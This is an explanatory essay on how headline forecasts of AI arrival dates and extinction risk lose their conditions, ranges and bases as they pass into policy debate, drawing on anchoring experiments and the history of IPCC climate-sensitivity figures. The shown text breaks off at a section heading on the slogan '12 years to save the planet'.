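# How single-number forecasts of AI risk and AI timelines become fixed points in policy debate

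## What a forecast says and what a single number leaves out

In *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future of AI, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. But they thought AGI would more likely than not come later. In January 2026, Sheridan wrote in the business magazine Inc. that Daniel Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027" (*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*).

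Most forecasts about advanced AI estimate either when some capability will arrive or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is informally called their p(doom), with "p" for probability. Forecasters tend to give both kinds of estimate with a wide range and several provisos, while journalists, ministers and legislators tend to repeat one figure, the forecast's headline number. It becomes a detached number when someone quotes it without the information needed to interpret it. Detached numbers matter partly because of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw earlier, and partly because a date can stay in a strategy document long after the forecaster has changed their forecast.

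### The five parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has five parts: the event, the period covered, the condition under which the forecast holds, the spread of possible values, and the basis, which may be a model, a survey or somebody's judgement.

A forecast means little unless it defines the event. People use "doom" for human extinction, for a permanent loss of human control, and for disasters that many would survive. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for "AI catastrophe". A few lines later, it reported the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, that human extinction within a decade was more than 10 percent likely. Extinction is one form of catastrophe, so a consistent person's figure for catastrophe has to be at least as high as their figure for extinction. Pooling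 the two mixes answers to different questions. Forecasts of dates have the same problem, and it gets worse the further away the date is. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that a long horizon gives the world more time to change, until the question no longer makes sense. For example, the news outlet whose reporting would have settled the question may have closed.

The period a forecast covers can change the probability by a factor of about ten. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years would become about 65 percent over a century, and a 10 percent chance over a century would be about 1 percent per decade. Hardly anyone thinks the risk from AI is constant, but the example shows that two people who both say "10 percent" can disagree widely about the risk if they mean different periods.

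Some forecasts apply only if certain events happen or if people don't take certain actions. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives dates that are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Without that condition, the dates look like a prediction of what companies and governments will do.

A single number leaves out the spread of a forecast, a problem weather forecasters have long debated. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) held that "no forecast is complete without a description of its uncertainty", and that decades of single values (a high of 70 degrees nine days from now) had left the public to guess how much confidence to place in them. For an arrival date, the spread is the range of years and the chance of each. Spread is less obvious for a yes-or-no event such as extinction, because "10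 percent" already covers both outcomes. There it is either the disagreement among forecasters or the range of probabilities that one forecaster would find acceptable. Sometimes a date comes with no probability. When Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to ask what probability the company meant, since some of its wording ("we expect") sounded like more than 50 percent.

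A forecaster can honestly give one date as a model's output and another as their own judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that two versions of the group's model in April 2025 gave 2027 and 2028 as the years by which there was a 50% chance that an AI better than the best human programmers would exist. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, gave 2030 as his own date because he allowed for the model being flawed or incomplete. Quoting 2027 as Lifland's opinion would therefore confuse the model's output with his own judgement.

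### One forecast, several correct numbers

Suppose that at the start of 2025 an invented forecaster writes down the following chances for the arrival of AGI.

| Arrival of AGI | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| 2026 | 10% | 14% |
| 2027 | 16% | 30% |
| 2028 | 12% | 42% |
| 2029 | 9% | 51% |
| 2030 | 7% | 58% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% in all | 78% |
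| 2036 to 2050 | 14% in all | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | |

The first two columns give a distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. Its mode, the single most likely value, is 2027. (The 20 percent for 2031 to 2035 is larger, but it covers five years at about 4 percent each.) Yet the forecaster thinks there is an 84 percent chance that AGI will arrive in some other year or not at all. The most likely outcome can be unlikely overall, especially when a prediction is detailed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the specific goals that the AIs in the scenario end up with, although the team was trying to choose the most likely ones.

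The median is the date by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of having arrived. In the table it falls in 2029, because the running total rises from 42 percent at the end of 2028 to 51 percent a year later. Other percentiles work the same way, with different cut-offs. The 10th percentile falls in 2026, and the 90th falls in late 2048 if the 14 percent for 2036 to 2050 is spread evenly across those years. The middle 80 percent of the distribution therefore spans about 22 years.

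This forecast has no mean, or ordinary average, because you can't average a date with "never". Replacing "never" with a far-off date doesn't help much, because the mean then depends heavily on the date chosen. If the last 8 percent all falls in 2100, the mean is about 2037, and if it all falls in 3000, the mean is about 2109. The median stays in 2029 either way, which is one good reason people who forecast arrival dates prefer it.

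"2027", "2029", "a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027" and "probably between 2026 and the late 2040s" all describe the invented forecaster's opinion. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year for AGI or that the forecaster sees a 70 percent chance of no AGI by the end of that year. A point estimate, a single value given in answer to an uncertain question, has a definite meaning only if the forecaster knows which value to give. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that whoever asks for a single value must either name the statistic they want, such as the mean or a percentile, or state in advance how they will score the answer. With the same beliefs, the forecaster should answer 2027 if there is a prize for naming the exact year, but 2029 if there is a fine for every year of error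 and "never" counts as some fixed distant year.

Now add a condition. Suppose the table holds only if no government or company slows development down, which the forecaster thinks 75 percent likely, and suppose that with a slowdown the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would be 10 percent instead of 30. The overall chance is then

$$0.75 \times 30\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 25\%.$$

The 30 percent forecast is conditional, while the 25 percent forecast is unconditional. The condition matters for policy because if a legislature slows development and 2027 passes without AGI, that is not evidence against the 30 percent forecast, which assumed no such slowdown.

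### Whose probability it is

These probabilities are subjective, meaning that they express degrees of belief, because there are no past cases of AGI from which to calculate a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the classic way of defining such a number to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A person's probability for an event is 30 percent if they consider 30 cents a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. This definition is harder to apply to the end of the world, because nobody could collect the winnings. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking only what price a person considers fair, whether or not anyone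 bets. A person may also consider a whole range of prices fair, in which case a single figure is more precise than their belief.

On the most permissive version of this view, a person's probabilities must only be consistent with the rules of probability and change in the prescribed way with new evidence. One researcher can then put extinction at 1 percent and another at 60 without either making a logical mistake. Calibration could make one figure better than the other. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them happen. Calibration also makes it reasonable to adopt someone else's number, such as a 10 percent chance of rain from a local weather forecaster with a good record. People who adopt an AI researcher's 10 percent chance of extinction are doing the same thing, but there is no record of past extinctions to support it.

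Most of the figures in circulation come from four kinds of source. Surveys combine many AI researchers' answers to the same questions into one figure, often the median. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, though on questions with short horizons. Modelling groups such as the AI Futures Project write down assumptions about what drives AI progress and run the resulting model many times with different inputs. Some of the best-known numbers come from individuals speaking for themselves. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The quotation gives a horizon (the next decade) and a basis (personal judgment), but no condition. The "greater than" sign makes 10% a floor, so the estimate could be much higher.

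### From author to strategy document

On the longest route to policy, an author publishes a forecast with its assumptions, a press release cuts it to a few paragraphs, a news report takes a figure from the release, a politician repeats the figure in a speech, and officials write it into a strategy. Few forecasts go through every step. *AI 2027* reached the American government more directly when Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

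A forecast can lose its attribution between two speeches by the same person. In February 2025, European Commission President von der Leyen said that "some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). On 20 May, she said that when the Commission negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025, as published by the chamber of commerce EACCNY). The timeline had hardly changed, but she now presented the forecast as the Commission's own expectation rather than that of an unnamed "some".

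The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement. In their letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, they said the Commission had disclosed after a lengthy process that it based the statement on remarks by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, the chip maker Nvidia and OpenAI. The scientists called these remarks marketing. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), an opinion piece critical of the Commission, quotes similar language from the AI Continent plan, the Commission's strategy for AI. The plan describes the next generation of models as "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", but the quoted passage does not name anyone who holds the expectation. The article shows that this wording had reached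 official strategy, but it doesn't establish that the expectation changed any particular spending decision.

### Accuracy and faithful quotation

The scientists' letter questioned whether AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 and whether the Commission had good evidence for thinking so. The change from "some" to "we" raises a separate question, which is whether the forecast was quoted faithfully. Whether a quotation is faithful doesn't depend on whether the forecast is right. If AGI had arrived in 2027, a headline that the invented forecaster "predicts AGI in 2027" would still have misreported someone who gave that year a 16 percent chance.

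Checking a forecast's accuracy is slow and often impossible. One outcome cannot show whether 60 or 70 percent was the better forecast. Telling them apart takes well over a hundred comparable questions with known answers, and extinction can provide at most one. Vague wording makes checking harder. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* observes that most real-world forecasts are unclear about both the event and the forecaster's certainty, and proposes a way to score them anyway, which it tests on fourteen documents about political affairs. Short-range AI forecasts are easier to score, but doing well on them is only partial evidence of accuracy on longer-range questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that two people can expect the same scores on AI benchmarks and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive,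 because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

To check a quotation, a reader needs only the original forecast and the five parts. Sheridan's sentence about Kokotajlo changed the event from AGI to the end of the world, which happens in only one of the scenario's two endings, in 2030. It also turned a most likely year into a flat prediction and left out the spread. A quotation can also make a forecast sound weaker. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described the Anthropic researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity within a decade. That phrase would fit a one-in-a-million chance as well as Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent.

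Authors sometimes share the blame. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including the Guardian, had compared the group's old mode with dates from a new model run on median inputs, and that part of the apparent delay therefore came from switching statistics. The group also conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The Guardian reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, but it compared that guess with new dates of the early 2030s and 2034 without saying that they were a different kind of number. The Irish Examiner ran the same text as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

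## Anchoring experiments since 1974 and what they predict for policy debate

A misquoted forecast can do harm because people who hear a number often don't form their own opinions independently of it. Evidence for this goes back to 1974, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got 10 and 45 percent in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

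Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, a 1995 paper, turned this into a standard procedure. A calibration group first estimates a quantity without seeing any number. The experimenters take a low and a high anchor from that group's answers, at the 15th and 85th percentiles. Other participants judge whether the true value lies above or below one of the two anchors, and then give their own estimate. The anchoring index compares the gap between the two groups' answers with the gap between the anchors:

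$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate}_{\text{high}} - \text{median estimate}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' median answers divided by the difference between their anchors. For the wheel of fortune experiment, it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference to the medians, and an index of 1 means that the medians were as far apart as the anchors. If 0.36 also held for AI risk, which nobody has shown, the median answer would be about 16 percentage points higher among people who first considered whether the chance of extinction was above or below 50 percent than among people who first considered 5 percent.

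People also anchor on numbers they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little. People make a similar error with events that require several steps. If a bag holds 90 percent red marbles, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row, returning the marble each time, is 48 percent. Yet most participants in a study by Maya Bar-Hillel preferred betting on this to betting on a single draw with an even chance. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because people start from the 90 percent and don't adjust down far enough. By the same reasoning, people will tend to overestimate the chance of a detailed scenario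 in which each step looks likely, and to underestimate the chance of a disaster that could happen in many separate ways.

### How well the effect holds up

The basic anchoring effect has appeared again when other laboratories repeated the experiments, unlike many famous findings in psychology. In the Many Labs project, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, more than 6,000 people in 36 samples answered four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest. The effect appeared on all four and was larger than in the original research.

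The largest meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* by Schley and Weingarten, combines 2,601 effect sizes. Across the 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one, the average difference was 0.825 standard deviations. If answers are normally distributed, the average person who saw the high anchor gave a higher estimate than about 80 percent of those who saw the low one. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) collected the raw data of 96 studies, with 21,359 participants and 88,914 estimates, in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*. They found no difference in anchoring between published and unpublished studies, or between studies with and without a preregistration (a plan that researchers file before they collect data).

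Schley and Weingarten's results vary widely, and about 94 percent of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so their average of 0.825 is a poor guide to how strongly a particular number will influence a particular debate. The effect is weaker for prices. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, examined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

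Anchoring also seems to require that people consider the number as a possible answer. In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that people could be anchored by incidental numbers, which they had not compared with the quantity in question. In one of their studies, people were willing to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) rejects this claim, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new studies. Schley and Weingarten likewise found weak or absent effects for incidental numbers, random numbers, and anchors on a different dimension from the answer (such as a length before a question about weight). A minister who reads "AGI by 2027" therefore has an anchor for the date of AGI, but is unlikely to shift their estimate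 because 2027 is printed at the top of a budget table.

### Why people move toward the anchor

There is no agreed explanation for anchoring. Suppose someone has to say whether AGI will arrive before or after 2027 and then name a year.

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. Someone who is given 2027 as a possible date for AGI starts there, moves to later years, and stops at the first one that seems plausible, perhaps 2032, although they would have found anything up to 2045 plausible too. A rival explanation is selective accessibility, which *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes as a kind of biased memory search. To test whether 2027 could be right, the person looks for facts that would confirm it, such as fast progress on benchmarks, and those facts are still uppermost in their mind when they choose a year. Under scale distortion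 theory, the anchor changes how people use the scale. Next to 2027, 2040 sounds very distant, so someone who thinks AGI is fairly far off may say 2035 instead of 2040 without having changed their mind about AI. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people dislike giving an answer that feels like an extreme departure from the anchor. Its preregistered studies used the last digit of participants' phone numbers to change how extreme an adjustment would seem.

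The evidence doesn't clearly favour any of these explanations. The simple form of the insufficient adjustment model implies that people move in only one direction from an anchor, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of this. However, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants that varied many design features, found a pattern that fits adjustment, or noise in people's answers, better than selective accessibility.

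The two accounts have different implications for policy. If selective accessibility is right, a headline number changes which arguments come to mind, which could affect what people support. If scale distortion is right, a headline number could change the figures people write in surveys without changing how worried they are.

### Estate agents, judges and other experts

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect a house for sale and estimate its value. The agents' information packs gave different listing prices. The first experiment had 21 agents and the second had 47. Margin Notes, a website that summarises Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, gives their anchoring index as about 40 percent and adds that the agents insisted the listing price was irrelevant to their valuations. Kahneman reports 48 percent for business students with no experience in the trade,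 so the professionals were only slightly less anchored. A listing price usually does carry information about what a house is worth, so the study is stronger evidence that people don't know what has influenced them than it is of error in their valuations.

Birte Englich and colleagues removed that ambiguity in 2006 by using dice, which could give no information about the case. They had 52 German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and roll a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence should be more or fewer months than the total, and then chose a sentence. Sentences averaged about 5.3 months of probation after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, an index of 0.42. But this is one small sample, and the meta-analysis found that random numbers generally have weak effects or none, so the size of the effect is somewhat doubtful.

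These two studies are usually cited to show that expertise gives no protection against anchoring, but more recent work contradicts that claim. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* trained some participants in a perceptual estimation task before they saw any anchors, and in two preregistered experiments they anchored less than novices. This design is stronger than comparing estate agents with students, because training is the only systematic difference between the groups. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found less anchoring among people who felt they knew more about the subject. But even close acquaintance with a subject doesn't remove the effect. *What have I just done?* found that anchors sway people's estimates of their own recent behaviour.

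An expert on estate prices gets feedback whenever a house sells. Nobody has had such feedback about AGI or extinction, so an expert on AI may still be closer to a novice at forecasting either one. This is an inference from the training experiments, which involved a skill that people could practise. A government also could not pick advisers who are naturally resistant to anchoring, because someone who resists an anchor on one question may well follow one on the next. Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and could not reliably measure who is susceptible.

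### When it is reasonable to move toward a number

A wheel of fortune knows nothing about the United Nations, so any movement toward its number is a mistake. When an informed person gives a number, ignoring it would often be the mistake. Suppose a reader starts with an estimate $x$, hears an expert's estimate $a$, and gives the expert a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-w)\,x + w\,a$$

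If two groups start from the same opinions and hear different values of $a$, their new estimates differ by $w$ times the gap between those values. The anchoring index is therefore equal to $w$. Now suppose the reader thinks that their own estimate is typically off by 10 points, that the expert's is typically off by 20, and that the two errors are unrelated. The best weight is then

$$w = \frac{1/20^2}{1/10^2 + 1/20^2} = 0.2.$$

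An anchoring index of 0.2 would be exactly right for this reader, but an experimenter who knew only the index could not tell whether the reader was biased.

Researchers can separate anchoring from learning by measuring how informative and irrelevant numbers affect answers to the same questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) does this for AI language models. It calculates an index for each kind of number and subtracts the irrelevant one from the informative one, so a judge who learns from evidence and ignores noise gets a large difference. The index uses logarithms, which suits estimates of extinction risk because they can differ by factors of a hundred. If anchors of 0.1 and 10 percent led to median estimates of 0.5 and 2 percent, the ordinary index would be only 0.15, although one median would be four times the other. The logarithmic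 index would be 0.30.

Reasonable learning from a forecast most easily turns into error when the forecast is repeated. A reader who thinks the risk of extinction is 2 percent, and gives a survey figure of 10 percent a weight of 0.2, will move to 3.6 percent. If they then read four more articles about the same survey and give each the same weight, as if it were new evidence, they will end up at about 7.4 percent, even though they learned nothing after the first article. This mistake is easier to make when articles don't say where the number came from, because the reader can't tell that all five rely on the same survey.

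### Precision, credibility and remedies

Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy reported in 2008 that people adjust less from a precise price than from a round one, which would suggest that "47 percent" anchors people more strongly than "about half". *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that precision had little or no effect. Because it was larger and preregistered, it is safer to assume that precision matters little.

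Results on the credibility of the source conflict somewhat. In the same metastudy, people anchored less on numbers that were less informative about the right answer. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* also varied the anchor's relevance, but found no effect. Schley and Weingarten's finding that random numbers have weak effects supports the metastudy. People probably discount numbers from sources that have no bearing on the question, though perhaps by less than they should. Neither study tested the kind of difference in credibility that matters for AI forecasts, such as that between a Nobel laureate and a company's press office.

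Warning people about an anchor is the easiest remedy, but it may not work. In a 1996 study, Timothy Wilson and colleagues told participants that a number might influence their answers, and the participants anchored anyway. Northcraft and Neale's estate agents believed that a number had not affected them, and people who believe this have no reason to correct for it. Financial incentives also seem to help little. Schley and Weingarten found smaller anchoring effects in studies that offered incentives, but those studies may have differed in other ways, and incentives made little or no difference when the metastudy assigned them at random.

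Listing reasons against an anchor can weaken its effect. In a 2000 study, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer showed 60 German car experts a used car, mentioned a high or low price, and asked half of them what spoke against that price. Experts who heard the high price still gave higher valuations, but the gap was much smaller among those who had given counter-arguments. Selective accessibility predicts this result, since arguing against a number brings to mind facts that the anchor had led people to neglect. A second number may help for a similar reason. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, a summary of a meta-analysis of legal experiments, reports that anchoring is weaker when a case contains several prominent numbers, and that data on remedies for anchoring in legal settings are scarce.

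There is only thin evidence that people should make their own estimate before hearing anyone else's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an online experiment in which people judged how likely defendants were to be arrested again. Some participants saw an algorithm's recommendation with the question, while others made a prediction first and revised it after seeing the recommendation. The outcomes were similar. An independent first estimate is still useful because it gives the group a record of what its members thought before they heard the number.

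### Experiments with AI numbers

Nobody appears to have published the standard anchoring experiment for AI risk or for the date of AGI. Researchers would show people a high or low probability of extinction, or an early or late date, at random, ask whether the true value is above or below it, and then ask for their own estimate. Three studies come close, and they suggest smaller effects than the classic experiments.

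Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, surveyed full-time workers in the United States and Japan in 2024. The workers first estimated what share of jobs generative AI would replace in one, five and ten years. The researchers then told some of them that "a well-known study" put the share at 14 percent, told others 47 percent, and asked again. They deliberately did not name the study or give a time horizon.

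On the ten-year question, 46 percent of the American workers and 59 percent of the Japanese workers repeated their first answer. The researchers also estimated how far a worker's answer moved for each point of distance between the study's figure and the worker's first estimate. Among workers with the same first estimate, this coefficient measures the same thing as an anchoring index.

| Question | United States | Japan |
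|---|---|---|
| Jobs replaced in 1 year | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Jobs replaced in 5 years | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Jobs replaced in 10 years | 0.07 | 0.11 |

So two similar Americans with the same first estimate for ten years ahead would end up about 2.3 points apart after hearing figures 33 points apart. Aoki and colleagues considered the pattern consistent with reasonable learning, because people changed their estimates more on more distant and uncertain questions. US workers who were confident in their first answer also changed it less on the five-year and ten-year questions. But every worker had just typed in an estimate and may have stayed close to it to look consistent. No group heard the number before making an estimate, so the study can't show how much of the difference from the wheel of fortune's 0.36 is due to the order of the questions.

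Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of forecast dates in a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs. The dates did not meaningfully change these estimates, even though the earliest and latest were 34 years apart. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job, and the researchers suggested that people may have found it more credible. According to the abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reading any of the three dates raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for policies such as a universal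 basic income. The study is a weaker test of anchoring than one that asks about the same event twice, because participants read a date for the arrival of AI but estimated a date for the loss of jobs.

The only one of the three that asked about catastrophe is an informal poll by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from September 2024. Participants gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and gave the probability again. The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned experts giving extinction a chance of around 5 percent, did worst at raising people's estimates, behind even a control argument about AI and music production. A reader pointed out the likely reason in a comment. The average first answer was 24 percent and the median 11 percent,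 so 5 percent was a low anchor for most people. With about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily be chance, and nobody saw a different expert figure for comparison. Still, campaigners who quote 5 percent to alarm an audience might first check what the audience already believes.

Arguments without an expert figure don't move people very far either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard University, found that the audience's average estimate of the risk rose by about 6 points over the event, from 50.5 percent. The audience was self-selected.

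### Predictions for policy debate

Most anchoring experiments give one person one number and last a few minutes, whereas policy debate involves groups that argue for months with many numbers in circulation. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* goes beyond individuals with a meta-analysis of simulated negotiations, in which the first offer had a significant effect on the final deal. But negotiators have an interest in the numbers they propose, and a legislature deciding how seriously to take extinction isn't negotiating a price. The evidence on duration is also weak, and *Anchoring effect*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes research as inconsistent on whether the effect lasts for a substantial time.

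Institutions can also keep a number for reasons unrelated to memory. A date may stay in a strategy because the budget depends on it or because changing it would reopen an argument. Sociologists use the term "anchoring device" for an agreed number that holds a policy debate together, which differs from psychological anchoring. And if many later estimates cluster around a famous figure, the forecasters may have anchored on it, or they may have looked at the same evidence. The experiments therefore support some predictions more strongly than others.

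1. The first figure that people consider will pull their later estimates toward it, upward or downward depending on where they started. The evidence for this is very strong over minutes and weak over months. The pull should be small among people who have already committed themselves to an estimate.
2. Experts will anchor less than laypeople but will not be immune. The common claim that expertise gives no protection is too strong. Experts in AI may have less protection than estate agents, because they get no feedback on long-range forecasts.
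3. General caveats, such as a reminder that forecasts are uncertain, will help little. A caveat which makes clear that the number answers a different question should help more, since people discount numbers that seem uninformative. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested warnings and relevance rather than the ranges and conditions that belong to a forecast.
4. Reasons against a figure, or a second prominent figure beside it, will weaken its pull more than a caveat will.
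5. Numbers will have more influence on distant and uncertain questions than on near ones. The job-replacement study is the main evidence, and its authors point out that workers may simply have taken the 14 or 47 percent as a long-term forecast.
6. People's estimates can move without any change in the policies they support. Menon and Zhang's results point this way for the general public. No comparable experiment covers legislators or officials, who may need a number to justify a decision they already favour.

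## Climate and pandemic figures that lost their conditions, 1979 to 2021

The term "anchoring device" comes from research on climate sensitivity, for which official reports gave the same range for more than twenty years while the underlying science changed. Climate figures and the British pandemic death figures of 2009 and 2020 have circulated for longer than most well-known AI forecasts, so it is possible to check who tried to correct them and whether the corrections worked.

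### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. It isn't a forecast for any particular year, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. In 1979 a study group of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated climate sensitivity at about 3 degrees Celsius, with a "probable error" of 1.5 degrees either way. The group examined results from two teams' climate models and allowed for possible errors in them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has given its own estimate in each of its main reports since 1990.

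| Report | Range (°C) | Central estimate (°C) | Probability attached to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | near 3 | "probable error" |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 | none |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 | none |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5 | none | "likely", in a loose sense |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 | about 3 | "likely" |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | none | "likely" |
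| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | 3 | "likely" |

In the IPCC's fixed vocabulary for probability, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent.

In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues asked why the range had not moved for almost two decades, although climate science had changed dramatically. They argued that scientists had kept the numbers by changing what the numbers meant. One way to do this, as the table shows, is to move the central estimate and leave the ends alone. The range also changed from a summary of model results to an expert judgement. The models that the IPCC reviewed in 1990 gave values from 1.9 to 5.2 degrees, but the IPCC kept the range at 1.5 to 4.5.

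The concept also changed, as Lahn explains in *Boundary Objects*. Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models with each other. It then became a shorthand for how much warming to expect, and later a property of the real climate that scientists could try to measure. The probability attached to the range changed too. Read strictly, a "probable error" marks out a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. In 2001 the IPCC called the same range "likely", and in 2007 it explained that it had not been using the word in its formal sense. By 2013 it was using the formal sense, so the range's stated probability had risen from perhaps 50 percent to at least 66 percent while its endpoints stayed the same.

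This stability was useful to people who didn't agree on what the range meant. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, made it one of his main messages to governments at the first conference under the UN climate convention, in Berlin in 1995. Modellers could keep treating climate sensitivity as an open question while negotiators treated it as settled enough to work with. Lahn calls it a boundary object, meaning something that groups with different purposes can use without agreeing on its exact definition. If the range had shifted with each generation of models, governments would have had an excuse to wait for the next one. But van der Sluijs (2010) argued that the IPCC's consensus approach gave scientific and political disagreement too little exposure.

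A simpler explanation for the fixed range is that the evidence didn't justify a narrower one. Much of the uncertainty comes from clouds, which are hard to model. The IPCC did change the range when it saw a reason to. It raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007, and put it back to 1.5 in 2013 after studies of recent warming gave low estimates. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence on physical processes, recorded warming and the distant past, and arrived at a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9 degrees. The IPCC narrowed its own range the following year. Both explanations are probably partly right. Weak evidence can explain why nobody narrowed the range before 2007, but not why the ends stayed at exactly 1.5 and 4.5 while the models, the central estimate and the meaning of the range all changed.

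Of the five parts of a forecast, the climate sensitivity estimate kept its spread but lost its basis. Governments received a range without a clear account of whether it rested on models, judgement or measurement. The IPCC corrected this over several decades by attaching a formal probability to the range and explaining the evidence for it. The range itself had become a fixed point, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing a range will stop a forecast from becoming one.

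Another climate figure lost the time period it depended on. Negotiators wanted a simple way to compare greenhouse gases, so in its 1990 report the IPCC converted each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The result depends heavily on the period chosen, because some gases leave the air sooner than others. A tonne of methane counted as 63 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 9 over 500 years. The IPCC offered the three periods as "candidates for discussion". According to Lahn, policymakers quickly adopted the measure as an unambiguous fact about the climate and used it to calculate emission limits and the price of carbon credits. The Kyoto Protocol used the 100-year values, which gave methane a third of the weight it would have had over 20 years.

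### "12 years to save the planet"

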